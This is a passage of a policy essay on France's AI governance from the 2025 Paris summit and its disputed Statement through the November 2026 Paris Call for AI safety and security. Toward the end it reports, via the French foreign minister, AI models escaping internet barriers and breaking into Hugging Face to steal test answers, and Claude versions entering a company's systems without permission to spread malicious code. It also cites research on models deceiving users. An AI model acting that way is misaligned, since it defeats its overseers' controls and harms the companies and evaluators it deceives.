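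INESIA gave France a counterpart to the British and American institutes, and put into practice the French AI commission's advice that the state should be able to evaluate advanced models. France had joined the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, before it had an institute to represent it. INESIA was a modest arrangement compared with the British institute, but it is the best evidence that the French government still took testing advanced AI seriously, regardless of what it chose to feature at the summit.

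### What governments agreed to in the Paris Statement

The Paris Statement was largely finished before the leaders arrived. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all member states had endorsed it by the evening of 6 February. The Council handled it as a non-binding instrument. The version the Council circulated the next day, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had a blank for the number of participating countries.

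The signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- a good effect on work and labor markets
- sustainability for people and the planet
- closer international cooperation on governance

"Safe" is thus one of seven adjectives in one of six priorities. In the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, "safe" occurs twice, both times in such a series of adjectives, and "safety" occurs four times, once in the name of the Bletchley Park summit. CSIS wrote that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This is an exaggeration about the word but more accurate about the substance, because the only risk the signatories named was to "information integrity", meaning disinformation and similar problems.

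The trust track's formula, "science, solutions and standards", also changed in the text. In the press kit, "solutions" had referred to tools for safety. The signatories used the formula to describe all of the summit's work, and called for solutions focused on open AI models, in compliance with each country's own framework. They did not address the dispute over whether open models make AI safer or easier to misuse.

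The signatories committed to very little in the Statement's paragraph on safety. They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which is, in diplomatic language, about the weakest way to acknowledge a commitment. They promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention the International AI Safety Report or the safety institutes. The Statement also omits the proposals that ministers had promised in Seoul on when risks become severe.

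The Statement offers more than the Bletchley Declaration on almost every subject other than safety. The Declaration was no more binding, and its signatories launched no foundation or observatory, but they warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI and set an agenda for addressing it. Fifteen months later, with more capable models in use, governments took up neither the warning nor the agenda.

### Sixty signatories, without the United States and Britain

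The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India and all 27 EU member states signed.

Other figures come partly from a faulty first version of the list. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also numbers the countries up to 58, but it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it names only 57. It then continues to 73 with organizations such as UNESCO, the OECD and Hugging Face, which the later version leaves out. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and Climate Action counted 61 countries alone, but neither figure matches the official list. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the French presidency said more countries might sign in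 the hours after the event, so the numbers may have changed while journalists were writing.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American government gave no immediate explanation. According to CSIS, it reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit what Vance told the summit about excessive regulation, and they mean the Americans were not seeking more on safety.

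The British government found the text too weak. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The second complaint was more likely about the dangers Britain had put at the center of the 2023 summit, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, than about military AI. A footnote restricts the Statement to civil uses of AI, but the previous summits had the same restriction, so Britain can hardly have expected the Statement to cover military uses.

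Britain may have had other motives. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson also said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, which would cover wanting to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Britain did join other initiatives at the summit. A few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so its concern with national security was evidently real.

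## Dario Amodei's "missed opportunity" and other verdicts on Paris

Others shared Britain's view that the Paris Statement was weak on security. On 11 February 2025, the day the summit ended, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a "missed opportunity". Other critics used the same phrase that month, but they disagreed about what had been missed.

### What Amodei wanted on the agenda

In his statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei thanked the French government for bringing companies, researchers and policymakers together, but argued that the discussions lacked urgency. He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to prioritize democracies' lead in AI, the technology's security risks, and the economic disruption it would cause.

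Of these, only the security risks are a safety matter in the sense used at Bletchley Park. Amodei feared that people outside any government could use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that powerful systems could act on their own in dangerous ways. He cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's own research, which had shown that models can deceive their users even after seemingly innocuous training. This was his strongest complaint, because France had left loss of control off the agenda. But he simplified the report by leaving out its experts' disagreement about loss of control.

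Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it to dominate others militarily, and he asked for more attention to the supply chain, including chips and the equipment that makes them. France could hardly have put this at the top of the agenda at a summit where it wanted China's signature.

Economic disruption, on the other hand, was already on the program. Amodei asked governments to monitor how AI affects the economy, as Anthropic had started doing that week with its Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use its models for. The future of work track had proposed a network of observatories for much the same purpose. Amodei expected a far bigger upheaval than the organizers did, and wanted governments eventually to ensure that everyone shared in the gains.

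On security, Amodei asked governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and to make it easier to measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behavior, with the help of outside evaluators. He was pleased that more than 16 companies had committed to such plans. But most of the original signatories had fallen at least partly short, so he had good grounds for wanting governments to step in.

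Amodei also ran a company with a stake in the rules. Anthropic had published its safety plan in September 2023 and described it as the first of its kind, so a law requiring such plans would burden it less than a competitor without one. Tighter control of chips would hamper Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. His proposals do not dispel the suspicion that talk of risk protects dominant companies. But outside testing would burden Anthropic too, and much of his evidence came from the scientific report, whose experts did not work for him. His timetable is the weaker point, because he gave no argument for it in the statement and the urgency of everything else depended on it.

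He was blunter later, on the technology podcast Hard Fork. According to a transcription by the blogger Manton Reece, he warned officials and company leaders that people would look back at their words in 2026 and 2027. At the Paris conference, he thought, "some people are going to look like fools".

### Critics who wanted a safety summit

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, shared Amodei's concern about security. He called the declaration weak and said "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards, as Davies reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. He also thought this weakness had led countries not to sign. That fits Britain's explanation for not signing, but not what is known of the American one.

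The United States may have weakened the declaration. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, cites a Times report that it had insisted on leaving out existential risk, environmental impacts and the United Nations. If so, it failed on the environment, which is in the declaration's title. American pressure could help explain why the declaration doesn't mention extreme risks, but Bouverot had her own reasons for keeping loss of control off the program.

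Ó hÉigeartaigh went further than Amodei and wrote that the hosts had "excised" discussions of risk rather than merely deprioritized them. Organizations that wanted to present security threats or company safety frameworks hastily arranged their own sessions in hotels around Paris. "Excised" is too strong for a summit that included a crisis exercise on cybersecurity, but it accurately describes how the summit treated loss of control. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of present harms was muted too, which undermines the idea that the wider agenda simply replaced one set of risks with another. He also admitted that he and others in AI safety had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

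Torchio (2025), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, gave a milder verdict in *The Paris Summit*. She called Macron's ambition to broaden the agenda "commendable" and thought that an approach combining safety with growth suited Europe. But she objected that the signatories made no substantial commitments on safety, even though they already had the finished scientific report.

The two analysts gave opposite advice about what to do next. Torchio considered the summit series the best hope for international coordination on safety, and wanted Europe to stay engaged and enforce its own AI laws. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back toward Bletchley's goals. He feared that mixing extreme risks with growth and inclusion would produce watered-down results on all of them. He preferred separate talks limited to the most advanced models,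 and thought the United States could accept such talks more easily because they would not require broad regulation. He added that a major international incident might make governments take the risks more seriously.

### AlgorithmWatch and the supporters of a wider agenda

AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, saw a different opportunity. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp wanted governments to challenge the belief that bigger AI is better. They objected to ever larger models that use huge amounts of water and energy, depend on people in precarious jobs, and mainly benefit a few companies. Macron had advertised French electricity to the summit with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Müller and Spielkamp thought this sounded like copying the United States.

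Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch welcomed Current AI and were glad that the sustainability of AI had become a subject of international politics. But AlgorithmWatch did not join the new environmental coalition, whose founding document contains no enforceable obligations, because it does not take part in "window-dressing". Like Amodei, Müller and Spielkamp had little faith in voluntary promises, but they disagreed with him about the technology itself. Amodei assumed that companies would build extremely powerful general-purpose AI and wanted democracies to get there first and safely, whereas Müller and Spielkamp wanted money and effort to go into smaller systems for particular social problems.

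The clearest endorsement of the change in emphasis came from three Oxford scholars. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the declaration a "welcome shift" away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. They preferred its attention to human rights, inclusivity, sustainability and above all the future of work. They also took seriously the point in Vance's speech that the loudest calls for safety rules often come from large companies that would profit from them. But they doubted that the Trump administration would use antitrust law against those companies, and argued that AI will serve workers only if governments back it with strong labor protections and incentives.

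Even so, their article is subtitled "A Missed Opportunity for Global AI Governance". They blamed the leading democracies for failing to agree on a common approach to regulation, and feared that American pressure was pulling the EU toward looser rules. Their case for the wider agenda is reasonable, since a worker who loses a job to AI needs protection whatever happens with frontier AI. But it does not show that governments had to drop frontier risks to provide that protection.

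The new subjects did not clearly gain from the change either. David Leslie, director of ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, told Davies that the declaration did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms". He thought "action" also had to mean redressing the harm that AI already does. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique welcomed the planned observatory on AI's energy use, but thought that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". Critics with very different priorities therefore agreed that the text lacked substance, which is a more damaging criticism of an "action" summit than that it neglected any one subject.

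### From Delhi to the Security Council

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Official delegations came from more than 80 countries. The final declaration has seven parts, or "chakras", one of them on democratizing AI resources. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank that works to prevent major risks from AI, headlined its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, or "seven chakras and zero constraints for AI".

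Macron's speech there on 19 February was close in spirit to the Paris summit. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he opened with the story of a Mumbai street vendor who could not get a bank account ten years earlier and now takes instant digital payments. He then discussed cooperation between France and India and the wider implications of AI.

By June Macron's emphasis had changed. At the close of the G7 summit in Évian, he called for international regulation of AI and said that nobody could any longer ignore its effects on "our democracies and our societies". He said advanced systems had to be kept from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who might threaten cybersecurity. DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026) reports that several democratic powers were to start building a platform for common AI standards.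 Shortly before the summit, Anthropic had restricted foreigners' access to some of its most advanced models at the direction of the US government, which gave Macron a practical reason to want closer cooperation with Washington. His argument in Évian resembled Amodei's about democracies, in that it dealt with who gets hold of powerful AI. He did not yet address AI that escapes control.

In September, France took its concern about loss of control of AI to the UN Security Council. The Council met at France's request on the 23rd to discuss AI and international security, and heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explained the request in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that in July, OpenAI models had got around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broken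 into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. He also wrote that several versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to spread malicious code using false identities. Barrot concluded that AI models can act outside the limits their designers intended, and that they are a very real threat when they do.

The incidents were brief, and people regained control. But they happened outside the staged scenarios that researchers had relied on in 2024, and Bouverot's remark that there was "no evidence" of the risk no longer described the French government's view. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been right that an incident could change the politics. Events had also supported Amodei's warning about looking foolish, although some of the evidence came from his own company's models.

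France was not among the more than 20 countries whose leaders supported an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. The office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the appeal two days before the Security Council met. Its supporters included the leaders of Germany, Spain and Canada, as well as Ursula von der Leyen. They asked for safety tests before release and independent evaluations, and proposed looking into an international oversight mechanism. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that a missing signature does not mean opposition, and the French minister for AI had not commented.

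### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting resulted in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government published the same agreement a day later as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and its preamble matches the French government's English version word for word. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) differs slightly because it omits "verification", which the French and Dutch versions list among the results that governments urgently need.

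The signatories took up much of what the Paris Statement had omitted. They named misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they named loss of control. They also cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Their promises fall under three headings:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
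- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks are known. They will also have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use.
- **Warning.** Companies and governments will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

France's older concerns are still visible. The stated ambition is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", so safety is again a condition for using AI widely, as in the trust track of 2025. Developers acknowledge the danger of people stripping safeguards from a model, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open models, which the French AI commission defended in 2024.

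Ten companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI, which had joined the Seoul commitments, did not sign. Neither did China or the United States, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

The number of countries that signed is uncertain because the Call remained open for signature. The Canadian list has six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) counted twelve on the Élysée's list on 10 November, including Kenya, but reported that the United Kingdom and Japan had attended without signing. By any of these counts, the Call had far fewer government backers than the Paris Statement's 60 signatories, and it lacked the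 American support that Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped a narrower focus would bring.

The Call is not binding. Technomedia points out that it has no timetable and no penalties, and asks who could force a developer to delay a launch if an independent test revealed a danger. The promise on outside testing is especially loose. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could refuse evaluators without clearly breaking its promise. The signatories do commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but this has little effect in a country without such standards. In the EU, the AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run standardized tests and report serious incidents.

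CeSIA concluded that the Call has little force. Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits, and in this respect they promised less than companies had in Seoul, where each agreed to stop at thresholds it set itself. In the Call, developers promise to be able to stop a model, but not to stop it at any particular point. But comparable test results and shared incident reports would help outsiders check on companies, which Bouverot had wanted in 2024. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, got an international text on the security risks he had raised, but not the government enforcement he had asked for.

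Macron explained on X that AI was advancing very quickly and that, "as we have already seen, this poses real risks to our collective security", in the translation by Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. He did not say in the post which events he meant, nor did he mention the 2025 summit. He was still interested in growth, and on 3 December he urged Europe to invest faster in AI to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).
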